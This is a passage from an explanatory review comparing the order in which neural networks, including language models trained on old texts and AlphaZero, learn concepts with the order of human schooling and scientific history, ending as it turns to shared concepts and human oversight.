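Even a perfect match with the Common Core would be evidence only about learner order, and specifically about the order in which schools teach skills. To compare models with the order in which children actually learn them, researchers would have to give the same problems to children of different ages, which Mishra and colleagues suggest but did not do.

The curriculum is a poor guide to historical order. Kindergarten pupils learn that 18 is one ten and eight ones, using the written decimal system that developed in India during the first millennium AD. They learn simultaneous equations in eighth grade, but Babylonian scribes were solving those more than two thousand years before that system existed. A model that learned these two topics in curriculum order would therefore learn them in the reverse of historical order.

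Decimals and fractions give a similar result. The Rhind papyrus, an Egyptian text from about 1550 BC, is full of fractions, while decimal fractions spread in Europe only after Simon Stevin promoted them in 1585. Models learn decimals first, although fractions are older. Both appear in the modern text that models are trained on, where a decimal looks almost like a whole number. Decimal notation took centuries to develop, but that doesn't make it harder to use.

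The 91 tasks have even less to do with history, because people did not discover concepts such as upper case and pronouns in an order that is useful for this comparison.

### Logic before language

If the order in which skills appear came mainly from the training text, a different start to training might change the speed of learning without changing the sequence much. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tried such a start by first training a small model, with 254 million weights, on about 2.6 billion tokens of formal derivations. A derivation starts from premises such as "P implies Q" and "P" and reaches a conclusion, here "Q", one rule at a time. The researchers used 247 rules from three kinds of logic and kept renaming the symbols so that the model could not rely on particular letters.

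They then discarded the parts of the network tied to the logical vocabulary, kept the inner layers, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. For comparison, they trained one model on the web pages alone and two others that began with different symbolic exercises, such as matching brackets or sorting.

The logic-first model reached 80 percent average accuracy on 17 of Liu's tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the plain model needed. Its final accuracy was 87.4 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the plain model, although the two predicted ordinary text almost equally well. This training order reversed the human one, since children talk for years before they study formal logic, if they study it at all.

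The sequence of skills changed less clearly.

| Models compared | Rho between orders | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and logic first | 0.80 | 14 |
| Plain and brackets first | 0.80 | 14 |
| Plain and algorithms first | 0.77 | 10 |
| Brackets first and algorithms first | 0.77 | 11 |
| Brackets first and logic first | 0.56 | 15 |
| Algorithms first and logic first | 0.90 | 13 |

The number of tasks varies between pairs, probably because Cheng and colleagues left out tasks that either model in the pair never learned. If so, shared failures can't inflate these correlations. An average of about 0.77 over the six pairs would then be better evidence of a common order than the same figure in the larger study.

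With so few tasks, though, the correlations are very imprecise. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, a rho of 0.80 over 14 tasks has a 95 percent interval from about 0.45 to 0.94, and the interval for 0.56 runs from 0.05 to 0.84. Each condition also had only one full training run. The skill orders of two plain models with different random starting weights might correlate at no more than 0.80, in which case the logic training would not have changed the order. The experiment shows that early training on logic speeds up learning, but not whether it changes the order in which skills appear.

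### How human text can supply the order

All four of Cheng's models read the same web pages, and those pages could have set the order by themselves. The simplest way is through frequency. Suppose a model needs K examples of a skill before it can perform it, and that an example turns up f times per token of training text. The skill then emerges after about

t = K / f

tokens. If K is 10,000 for every skill, and simple addition occurs once in a million tokens, the model learns addition after 10 billion tokens. If simultaneous equations occur once in 50 million tokens, it learns them after 500 billion. Both skills are equally hard for this imaginary model, but it follows the school curriculum because people write about addition more often.

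People write more about elementary things. They learn arithmetic before algebra, many never go on to algebra, and a text about algebra uses arithmetic on nearly every page. So how often a skill appears in human writing partly reflects how early people learn it. Mishra and colleagues suggest that human data may be the source of the order they found.

Textbooks add a second route, because they explain easy material before the hard material that depends on it. Shuffling destroys most of this order but preserves it within each passage. Cheng and colleagues trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, long enough for a definition followed by a worked example but not for a whole course. A hard problem may therefore appear in training just after the easier explanation.

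Developers can also impose an order of their own. OLMo-2 7B trained on 3.9 trillion tokens of general web text and then on 843 billion tokens with a focus on mathematics and science. If its harder mathematical skills improved late, one reason could be that people had saved the best material for the end. (This doesn't affect the 91-task study, which stopped at a trillion tokens.)

Liu and colleagues stress that the order is similar in models with different training data. Amber learned mostly from natural language and Crystal from a mixture with much more code, yet their orders have a correlation of 0.87. The order therefore probably doesn't depend on the details of one dataset. People may still influence it, because both datasets consist largely of what people chose to write, and addition is more common than simultaneous equations in both.

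The exact order of the training text seems to have little effect on the order in which skills appear. The Pythia models all trained on the same text in the same order, but the average correlation among the four in Liu's table is 0.81 or 0.82, about the same as for all pairs. If the order of the text had much influence, these four should correlate more strongly than models from different families.

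Writing words backwards is an exception to the human order. A child who can spell "cat" can soon spell it backwards, well before learning French or the currencies of the world. The models learned translation but mostly never learned the combined tasks that ended in reversed words. This could be because people hardly ever write backwards, or because models process text in tokens that often cover several letters, so they don't receive each letter separately. Either way, how easy a skill is for people is a poor predictor of when models learn it if human text contains few examples of it.

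Frequency can't be the whole explanation, and theories discussed later try to explain why networks learn simple things first even when frequencies are equal. The learning curves alone can't separate the two influences, because they show only t, and a skill can come late because K is large or because f is small. But the training text of OLMo and Pythia is public, so researchers could count how often each of the 44 school skills occurs in it and check whether the count predicts the order better than the school grade does. They could also train a model on text in which fractions are as common as whole numbers and see which it learns first.

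## Language models trained only on old texts

A language model that can explain relativity was trained on many explanations of it, so its answer isn't evidence that it could have discovered the theory. To avoid this problem, several groups have trained models only on text from before a chosen date. They can then check whether a model arrives at anything that people discovered later. This allows a direct comparison with the historical order, which the school curriculum and the 91 small tasks could not provide.

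### General relativity from a library that ends in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested the best-known version. He asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein started from the equivalence principle, the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. He had the idea in 1907 and had published it by 1911, so a complete library from that year would already contain it. He still had to find the right mathematics of curved space and time, which took him until November 1915. To test whether a model can find the principle itself, the library would have to end between 1905, when Einstein published special relativity, and 1907.

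Five researchers set out a fuller procedure, the Einstein Test, in May 2026. An expert committee picks a breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The testers tell the system which problems were unsolved at the time, without hinting at the solution. The system can ask for experiments, and a team supplies the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

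Einstein might have failed this test, because a run ends if the system gives a wrong answer and asserts that it is right. In 1913, he and Marcel Grossmann published field equations that they believed were correct and later had to abandon.

### Three models and a near miss

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared their model, TypewriterLM, with other historical models. They described events to each model and counted an event as recalled if the model could add correct information of its own. They also gave the models ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science on which random guessing scores about 25 percent.

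| Model | Text ends | Weights | Tokens of text | Recall, events before cutoff | Recall, events after cutoff | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |

(The recall figures are for versions tuned to answer questions, and the science scores for versions without that tuning.)

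Michael Hla built GPT-1900 for an experiment called Machina Mirabilis, the most direct attempt at rediscovery so far. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes the aim as seeing whether the model could work out quantum mechanics on its own. Hla described experimental observations to the model and asked it to explain them. In one answer about light, the model referred to "definite quantities of energy".

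That is close to what Einstein proposed in 1905, but he also gave the size of each quantity, E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. This formula gives predictions that experiments can check. The model's phrase doesn't specify a size, so it can't be tested in this way. The model could also have assembled the phrase from familiar parts, because nineteenth-century authors often wrote of definite quantities of heat or electricity, and Newton had described light as particles.

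An answer like this is hard to score because the reader knows the right answer and can recognise it in a vague sentence. A fairer score would count how often the phrase appears over many attempts, and how often it appears when the observations in the prompt have nothing to do with quanta. Modern ideas may also have entered during tuning. Luo and colleagues point out that GPT-1900 learned to answer questions from responses that modern language models had written freely.

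Levine and colleagues, who made Talkie, gave it a task with a clearer score. They asked it to write short programs in Python, a language from 1991, after showing it a few other Python functions as examples. Talkie had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct program. This is a generous test, since a model with a 1 percent chance on each attempt would solve a problem 63 percent of the time. Even so, Talkie solved far fewer problems than a model of the same design trained on the web, and its correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

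Levine and colleagues think this success suggests that the model understands inverse functions, but with so many attempts, it may have been a lucky edit. Either way, the examples supplied the new idea of a program, so the test shows more about what a model can learn from a prompt than about what it can discover.

The same researchers used Talkie to measure the surprise of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The surprise of a text is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it, and they divided this by the text's length. Surprise rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. One could use this measure to check whether discoveries made soon after the cutoff have lower surprise than later ones, but it also depends on vocabulary. For example, a description of the laser could have high surprise because the word "laser"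 didn't exist in 1930, even if the idea might have seemed natural then.

### Leaks and small libraries

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to their source, though they ran no discovery test. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The source was later volumes of journals founded before 1913, which passed the filter because library catalogues can date a journal by the year it began. Talkie's makers found that it had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

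The low recall of later events in the table can understate leakage, because the models also fail to recall many events from before their cutoffs. If Talkie recalls leaked events as readily as events before its cutoff, then about 1.7 percent of later events left usable traces in its training text (0.9 divided by 53.3). The same calculation gives 3 percent for TypewriterLM. Some of these recalls may be lucky guesses, but even a very small leak can invalidate a discovery test. If one token in ten million were modern, Talkie's training text would contain 26,000 modern tokens, enough for a chapter on relativity.

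A model's small scale makes its failures as hard to interpret as its successes. GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the school science test, although the modern wording of the questions may put it at a disadvantage. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion weights, scores 51.6 percent. We wouldn't expect a model that has learned as little science as GPT-1900 to discover quantum mechanics, so we can infer very little about language models in general from its failure to do so.

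More old text would help, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, but much of it is in poor condition. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. The libraries also contain little of the relevant science. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's text, and nearly all the text in both libraries is English, whereas Planck and Einstein published their main papers in German.

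In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues use a modern model instead of training one on the limited supply of old texts. They disguise known discoveries by removing the technical terms and present them as puzzles. But a model that knows the original solution may recognise the puzzle, and the experimenters would find that hard to detect.

### Can a language model make the jump?

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models cannot make the step from experience to new axioms. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction invents a cause or a new rule that would explain a surprising result.

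Zahavy argues by elimination that Einstein reached the equivalence principle by simulating an experience. Einstein couldn't have reached it by induction, because Newton's theory made almost no errors to learn from. Astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. He couldn't have deduced the principle either, since it was one of his premises for general relativity. Instead, he imagined a physicist in an accelerating box, where dropped objects seem to fall just as they do on Earth, and decided that the two situations were the same. Language models have the vocabulary of physics without any experience of falling, so Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

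Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. A model that passed Hassabis's test with a complete library up to 1911 would therefore not be evidence against Zahavy's view, because the library would contain the principle.

The step about induction is the weakest. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and Newton's theory didn't explain why. The coincidence caused no errors in prediction, but it was published, so a model trained on physics texts could detect it. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, summarise a similar reply by Farmer, who argues that recognising two separately developed structures as the same doesn't require a body.

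They also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin that matters more for the question of order. Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory, treating gravity as the effect of a particle. Einstein couldn't have done this, because quantum field theory came after general relativity. But a learner that met quantum field theory first could, and it would then learn the two theories in the opposite order from people. Physics does not seem to fix the order in which these two theories are learned.

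Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of hν. They say that classical physics had predicted infinite radiation from a hot object, and that this absurdity forced him to change the rules without any help from his senses. But physicists didn't complete the classical formula that gives the infinity until 1905. In October 1900 Planck was adjusting an older formula to fit new measurements, and he looked for a justification after he found an equation that worked. Induction therefore played a larger part than Balani and Panda allow, although the units of energy were still a new assumption. Planck's case does show that a major discovery need not begin with an imagined physical experience.

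*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tested part of the jump in 14 language models. In the simplest puzzle, two boxes contain one object each, and the model has to fill a hidden box between them. An arrow leads from the first object into the hidden box, and every object in the hidden box has an arrow to the last object. With no further conditions, the natural answer is one object.

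The researchers then add an operation that rearranges the objects in the hidden box. It must move something, undo itself when repeated, and leave in place the object that the first arrow points to. The box can hold at most three objects. Because one object must stay in place and two others must swap, the box must hold exactly three.

On one family of puzzles, three of the models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all 13,300 answers to puzzles with conditions, the models gave the excluded default once. Language models can therefore abandon a natural answer and construct an unusual one when someone tells them what is wrong with the first. The AI that wrote the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture did this on a much larger scale when it built the proof's strange code. But Einstein had to work out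 the conditions himself, and Shi and colleagues leave that part for later research.

### Did AI go through physics backwards?

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, claim that AI's contributions to physics have followed human history in reverse. In their outline, people first predicted patterns, as Mayan astronomers did with eclipses, then found laws that fit data, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and finally built theories such as relativity on principles. They say AI started with laws, when programs such as BACON, Eureqa and SINDy extracted equations from data. The most prominent recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein structures and GraphCast for weather, predict very well without giving equations.

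The dates support this only for the most famous systems, such as BACON from the late 1970s and GraphCast from 2023. Ning Qian and Terrence Sejnowski used a neural network to predict features of protein structure in 1988, about twenty years before Eureqa. The search for formulas has also continued. Shalyt and colleagues themselves mention a formula for the concentration of dark matter and recent work in which language models found expressions for particle scattering. According to NYU Abu Dhabi's *New Study Shows AI Recreates Foundations of Particle Physics*, fairly simple AI methods have recovered patterns from experimental data that took physicists decades to identify. Prediction and the search for laws have developed at the same time, though prediction has had greater success lately.

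Shalyt and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the reversal is not a universal law and that it reflects human incentives, and they note that Kepler thought he was explaining the planets' motion, not just fitting data. Their comparison covers only two of the three human stages, because they found no AI discovery that fits the third, and with only two stages a reversal could easily be chance.

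More importantly, no single system went through these stages. People built BACON and GraphCast for different purposes, and the sequence shows what researchers wanted and had the means to build, rather than the order in which a network learns physics.

### What a test of order would need

Testing a model with one cutoff date on one target can show whether it finds that target, but not whether models find things in the human order. To test the order, researchers would have to train the same design on a series of text collections, ending for example in 1850, 1875, 1900 and 1925. The collections should all be the same size. Otherwise the later models would do better simply because they were trained on more text.

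Each cutoff would also need several discoveries as targets, because a model can easily match the order of a short list by chance. The targets should be ideas that the evidence of the time already supported. Reading could not have revealed X-rays in 1890, because discovering them required an experiment. Natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced in 1858, would be a better target for these models than relativity, since much of the evidence for it was available in English.

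The researchers would have to fix the scoring rule before anyone saw an answer. For light quanta, the rule could require the answer to state that the energy of each quantum is proportional to the light's frequency. The researchers could also write down rival explanations from the period and measure which one the model gives the highest probability as they add more of the evidence to the prompt. The discovery that needs the least evidence would rank first, and the researchers could then compare the ranking with the dates of the discoveries.

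Scoring both the answers models write and the probabilities they assign to given answers would be sensible, because the two can give different results. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Talkie did best among the models scored by the probability they assigned to authentic answers from the period. When models had to write their own answers, commercial systems did better than the historical ones. A historical model might therefore assign the right hypothesis a higher probability than its rivals well before it could state it, and the gap could differ from one discovery to the next.

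## What sets the order in which a network learns

Nobody has yet tested the models trained on old texts on a series of discoveries, so there is no order to compare with the human one. The other systems do have an order to compare, although researchers trained most of them only a few times.

| System | Human order used | What agreed | What did not | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess concepts | Learner | Material before king safety, threats and mobility | Nothing definite, since many concepts appeared together | 2 for the probes, 3 for the weights in evaluations |
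| AlphaZero, chess openings | Historical | Standard openings before accurate piece values | The program's choices narrowed, people's widened | 3, and a fourth for the Ruy Lopez |
| AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo | Learner | Capture before life and death | Ladders came late | 1 main run each |
| AM | Historical | Numbers, multiplication, primes, Goldbach's conjecture | Sets came first | 1 program |
| Language models, grammar | Learner | Three skills in the children's order in 46 models | 2 models | 48 |
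| Language models, school mathematics | Learner | Lower grades mostly first | Some fraction skills never appeared | 3 models |
| Language models, 91 tasks | None | The models with each other (mean rho 0.81) | 22 of 76 combined tasks came before one of their parts | 1 per model |

Only two rows in the table use the historical order, and in one of them Lenat chose the concepts his program AM started with. Most of the agreements involve concepts that depend on each other, or models that learned from human writing. The disagreements have less in common and probably have several causes.

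### Prerequisites

People and machines both have to understand material before they can understand sacrifices, and multiplication before primes. These shared prerequisites explain much of the agreement in the table, but they don't set the order of concepts that don't depend on each other, such as mobility and king safety in chess.

A network can also build the parts of a skill long before its answers improve. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that at first performed poorly on both training examples and new ones. They gradually built "quiet" internal features, then suddenly mastered the whole task. A behavioural test would show only the sudden improvement.

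The 22 exceptions among the combined language tasks don't refute this explanation. Liu and colleagues stress that their prerequisites describe how they constructed the tasks, which may not be how a model performs them. A model could learn to turn "run" into "RUNNING" from capitalised headlines without treating the ending and the capitals as separate steps.

### Frequency and payoff

A network reduces its average error fastest by learning whatever comes up most often. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of what networks learn and when. Their quantization hypothesis has three parts. Knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, which a network either has or lacks. Some quanta reduce the error more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness. Finally, their frequencies follow a power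 law, so that the k-th most common piece is useful on a share of examples

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. After a network has learned the first n pieces, its remaining avoidable error is proportional to the total frequency of the missing ones, which is roughly n^−α. If the time needed to learn a piece is inversely proportional to its frequency, the k-th piece takes k^(α+1) times as long as the first. For α = 0.4, the tenth piece takes 25 times as long and the hundredth about 630 times.

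Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 artificial subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether a particular three bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks were equally hard but differed in frequency, with α set to 0.4. As training data and network size grew, networks learned more of the subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. Performance on each subtask improved suddenly, while the average error fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real text, where predictions of a given word usually improved at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on many pieces of knowledge.

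*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to models that read the same text repeatedly, and points out that repetition doesn't create new rare skills. But frequency seems to be a better guide to the order in which skills are learned than to how long each takes. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two similar tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn.

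Their explanation involves the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. They used Adam, which rescales the change to each weight, so a weak signal can still produce a large step. While the network is learning the common task, that task's errors determine the direction of almost every step. Once it has learned the task, those errors disappear and the rare task's errors determine the direction instead. With an extreme version of this rescaling, the rare task takes about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it is. With plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale, the delay keeps growing as the task gets rarer.

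In a game, a concept is more useful the more often it changes the result. Lost pieces decide most games between weak chess players, so it makes sense that AlphaZero relied on material first. King safety matters more once both sides have stopped giving pieces away. A self-taught Go program gains little from learning ladders while it and its opponent both avoid them. Usefulness therefore accounts for why programs learn about material early, as beginners do, and ladders later than beginners do, but the explanation would be more convincing if someone had measured usefulness. Researchers could correct a program's mistakes on one concept at a time, at different stages of training, and count how many more games each corrected version wins.

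### A network whose order one can calculate

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the order of learning exactly for a very simple network. It receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. It has two layers of weights and no other operations, so its prediction is

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

The network learns patterns that link groups of items to groups of properties. Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All of them grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The data then contains one pattern common to all four items, one that separates animals from plants, one that separates the canary from the salmon, and one that separates the oak from the rose. Their strengths are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1. Broader patterns are stronger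 because they involve more items and properties.

Let a be the strength that the network has given a pattern so far and s the pattern's true strength in the data. Then a grows according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow again at the end because little remains to learn. The factor a is there because the two layers multiply each other, so neither can make much progress while the other is close to zero. If the pattern starts at a small strength a₀, the network has learned half of it at about

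t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀).

For a₀ = 0.001 and s = 4, this gives ln(4,000)/8, or about 1.0 in units of τ.

| Pattern strength s | Half learned, two layers | Share learned by time 1.5, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 98% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 17% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2% | 0.7 |

(Saxe and colleagues time nearly complete learning instead, which doubles the figures in the second column but leaves the order unchanged.)

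A two-layer network almost finishes learning the strongest pattern before it makes much progress on the weakest. A one-layer network learns all three at about the same time, although it can represent exactly the same things. So the order depends on how the network learns as well as on what is in the data.

Children also generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones. The network even makes temporary childlike mistakes. For a while, its prediction that a salmon can fly gets stronger, because it has learned that salmon resemble canaries but not yet how they differ.

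This network is far simpler than AlphaZero. A linear network can't work out whether a ladder succeeds, and its training data never changes. The strength s also combines how common a pattern is with how many properties it covers, so the model doesn't separate frequency from simplicity. The model does show that a fixed learning order can arise without human text and without anyone choosing the order of the training examples.

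### A bias toward simple functions

In many experiments, networks learned simple functions before complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that when several features predict the answer equally well, networks rely entirely on the simplest. A network might therefore never learn a concept that people find useful if a simpler substitute is available.

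Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reviews two approaches. Some researchers study the network's design, since even random weights produce simple functions more often than complicated ones, while others study the learning process, as Saxe and colleagues did. *SimBa* (2024) summarises evidence that three common design components favour simple functions: normalisation, which keeps activations within a standard range; rectified units, which set negative values to zero; and residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged. AlphaZero's network uses all three components.

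The choice of optimiser can reverse the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model. In a two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon strengthens all patterns at the same speed. Each layer's share of a pattern grows in proportion to time, so the product of the two shares grows with time squared and reaches the pattern's full strength, s, after a time proportional to √s. Patterns of strength 4, 2 and 1 therefore finish in times with the ratio 2 : 1.4 : 1, so the network learns the weakest pattern first, whereas gradient descent learns it last.

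Dragutinović and colleagues also trained an image network on handwritten digits, adding a bright pixel whose position identified the digit. With ordinary gradient descent, the network relied mainly on the digit's shape, but with the full version of Muon it ended up relying more on the pixel. The images were the same, so the data alone did not determine which feature dominated.

The language models in Liu's comparison were all trained with Adam or a close variant, which may explain some of the 0.81 agreement between them. One could measure how much by training two otherwise identical models, one with Adam and one with Muon, and running the 91 tasks on their checkpoints.

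### People and networks with the same lessons

In most of the cases in the table, people and machines learned from very different experiences, but one experiment gave them the same ones. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wings, body pattern and antennae. One of these features gave the right answer for six of the eight kinds of bug, and the other two were exceptions. For each person, the researchers trained a small two-layer network on the same 240 trials in the same order.

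Some people saw the same mixture of bugs throughout. They and their networks learned the rule before the exceptions. In the first 48 trials, people were right about the exceptions only 44 percent of the time. This is worse than guessing, as one would expect if many were applying the rule to every bug. The networks made the same mistake. Their accuracy typically passed 60 percent after 48 trials for the ordinary bugs and after 144 for the exceptions.

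Other people saw either more and more exceptions or fewer and fewer as they went along. A final test without feedback showed how many had learned both the rule and the exceptions.

| Order of lessons | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, then more exceptions | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Same mixture throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| More exceptions first, then the rule | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The order of lessons affected people and networks in the same direction. Some of the resemblance comes from the method, because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match the human learning curves, and assumed that 30 percent of responses were random lapses. But the advantage of teaching the rule first didn't depend on that choice, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried. Teaching the rule first also made people more accurate on the ordinary bugs, but it made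 the networks slightly less accurate on them, apparently because the networks forgot earlier lessons.

In a second experiment, 1,027 people first practised on other bugs with a rule that used either one feature or two. After one-feature practice, teaching the rule first raised the share who had mastered the new task by the end of training from 41.7 to 78.8 percent. After two-feature practice, it raised the share from 51.4 to 73.4 percent. Rubruck and colleagues think that people who have learned to ignore a feature need more help to start using it again. The best order therefore depends partly on what a learner already knows, and a network that starts from random weights has no earlier learning.

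The experiment is good evidence that people and networks share a preference for the simple rule. It is weaker evidence about longer sequences, because a rule and its exceptions can be learned in only two orders. The rule also covered three-quarters of the bugs in the unchanging mixture, so its frequency, as well as its simplicity, could explain the preference there.

### Architecture and search

A network's design affects which computations are easy for it, but it is hard to isolate how much the design affects the order of learning. A Go program built on a transformer has the same trouble with encircled groups as programs that use small filters, so the filters no longer look like a good explanation for that weakness. The language models in Liu's comparison are all transformers, so we can't tell from their agreement what a different design would do.

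Search affects the order through a clearer mechanism, because it reaches further ahead once the network discards bad moves. If each position has 30 legal moves and the network favours none of them, there are 30 positions after one move and 900 after two, so 800 simulations can't cover even one move by each side. If the network considers only four moves per position, 800 simulations cover every line of four moves and almost half of the lines of five. The real search is less even, going deeper along promising lines and ignoring others. Early in training, search can therefore show that a capture wins a piece, but not that a slow attack will succeed.

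This fits AlphaZero's early reliance on material and its later progress with king safety. Search can't be necessary for a stable order, though, because language models train without it.

### Data that the learner makes for itself

In self-play, how often a concept appears in the training games depends on what the network has already learned. McGrath and colleagues kept a store of the latest million positions, which at the start came from completely random games. Training processes that many positions in fewer than 250 steps. Every 1,000 steps, a newer network replaced the one generating games, and this had happened 25 times by step 25,000, when familiar openings began to spread.

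So the random games were long gone by then, and something else must have made the network suddenly start learning openings. A likely cause is that the players had improved slightly. Once both sides can count material, a bad opening starts to lose games, and the network can learn from those losses. McGrath and colleagues expect that updating the players faster or slower would change when this happens. They also chose their training settings to make the final program strong, so other settings might produce a different timetable.

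The order in which a network sees its examples can matter even when the examples stay the same. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using 0.3 percent of the possible inputs. With the examples reshuffled on every pass, accuracy on new inputs was 0.30 percent after 5,000 passes. With either of two fixed orders, accuracy reached 99.5 percent within 660 passes. One of those orders was random but repeated on each pass.

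LeDoux's explanation is that each training step changes the weights and so affects what the network learns from the next example. These effects add up if the examples repeat in the same order, but cancel if they are reshuffled. The order even determined the main frequency of the waves that the network used for arithmetic. This evidence comes from one researcher's work on one task, and language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times, so these effects have little chance to build up. That may be why the Pythia models, which were all trained on their text in the same order, agreed with each other only slightly better than with other models (an average rho of 0.82 compared with 0.79).

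### Chance

Two AlphaZero runs can learn the concept of material at the same point in training and still come to prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found a similar mixture of consistency and variation in networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. All the networks used the same kind of algorithm, which represents the elements as matrices. But several sets of matrices work, and which sets a network learned, and in what order, varied with its random starting weights.

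The linear network helps explain why chance affects some comparisons and not others. Suppose two patterns both have strength 1, but one starts at 0.002 instead of 0.001. It will be half learned at time 3.1 instead of 3.5, and the other pattern would need to be about 13 percent stronger to catch up. A lucky start like this can therefore reverse the order of two nearly equal patterns, but not if one is twice as strong as the other. If AlphaZero behaves similarly, its runs should learn concepts of very different value, such as material and space, in the same order, but differ on moves of almost equal value.

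### What shaped human history

Human history had influences that a training run lacks, the most important of which is probably teaching. Only one person has to discover a concept before others can learn it, and Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that people learn mathematics through stated rules and principles, not just from large numbers of questions and answers. A self-taught network has to discover even the ideas that a teacher could explain in a minute. Some ideas, such as decimal notation, were hard to discover but are easy to teach, so students may learn them early even though people found them late.

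Notation affects which ideas are easy to find. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi wrote out his algebra in words. In 1591 François Viète began to use letters for known quantities as well as unknown ones, which let him write a single formula for a whole class of equations. AlphaZero's designers gave it a convenient notation, with a separate grid for each type of piece, so that even an untrained network could easily count pieces. People developed some mathematics to make up for the tools they lacked. John Napier published his logarithms in 1614 to save astronomers and others from long multiplications, which a computer can do quickly without logarithms.

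Fashion also influenced which chess ideas people pursued. The Romantics valued beautiful attacks, and the Berlin defence became popular after Kramnik relied on it in the match that won him the world title. AlphaZero's training rewards only game results, and that goal never changes.

People also tend to work on the problems they have at the time. Mathematicians long had little reason to accept square roots of negative numbers, because when one turned up in a quadratic equation, they could say that the equation had no solution. This was harder to do with cubic equations. The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has the solution 4, but the formula Girolamo Cardano published in 1545 reaches it through the square root of −121. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli showed how to calculate with such roots and recover the 4. Schools now usually introduce these numbers through quadratic equations, and many pupils never see the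 cubic formula. A language model that learns from modern textbooks would probably learn them in the school order, without the problem that first made people take them seriously.

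## What shared and unshared concepts mean for human oversight

The optimiser, the training data and chance can all change the order in which a network learns concepts. People who oversee an advanced system might not mind this, as long as it ends up with concepts they share. Some researchers expect that it will, because they think the world determines which concepts are worth having. Others expect systems to outgrow human concepts as they become more capable.

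### Concepts that the world may fix

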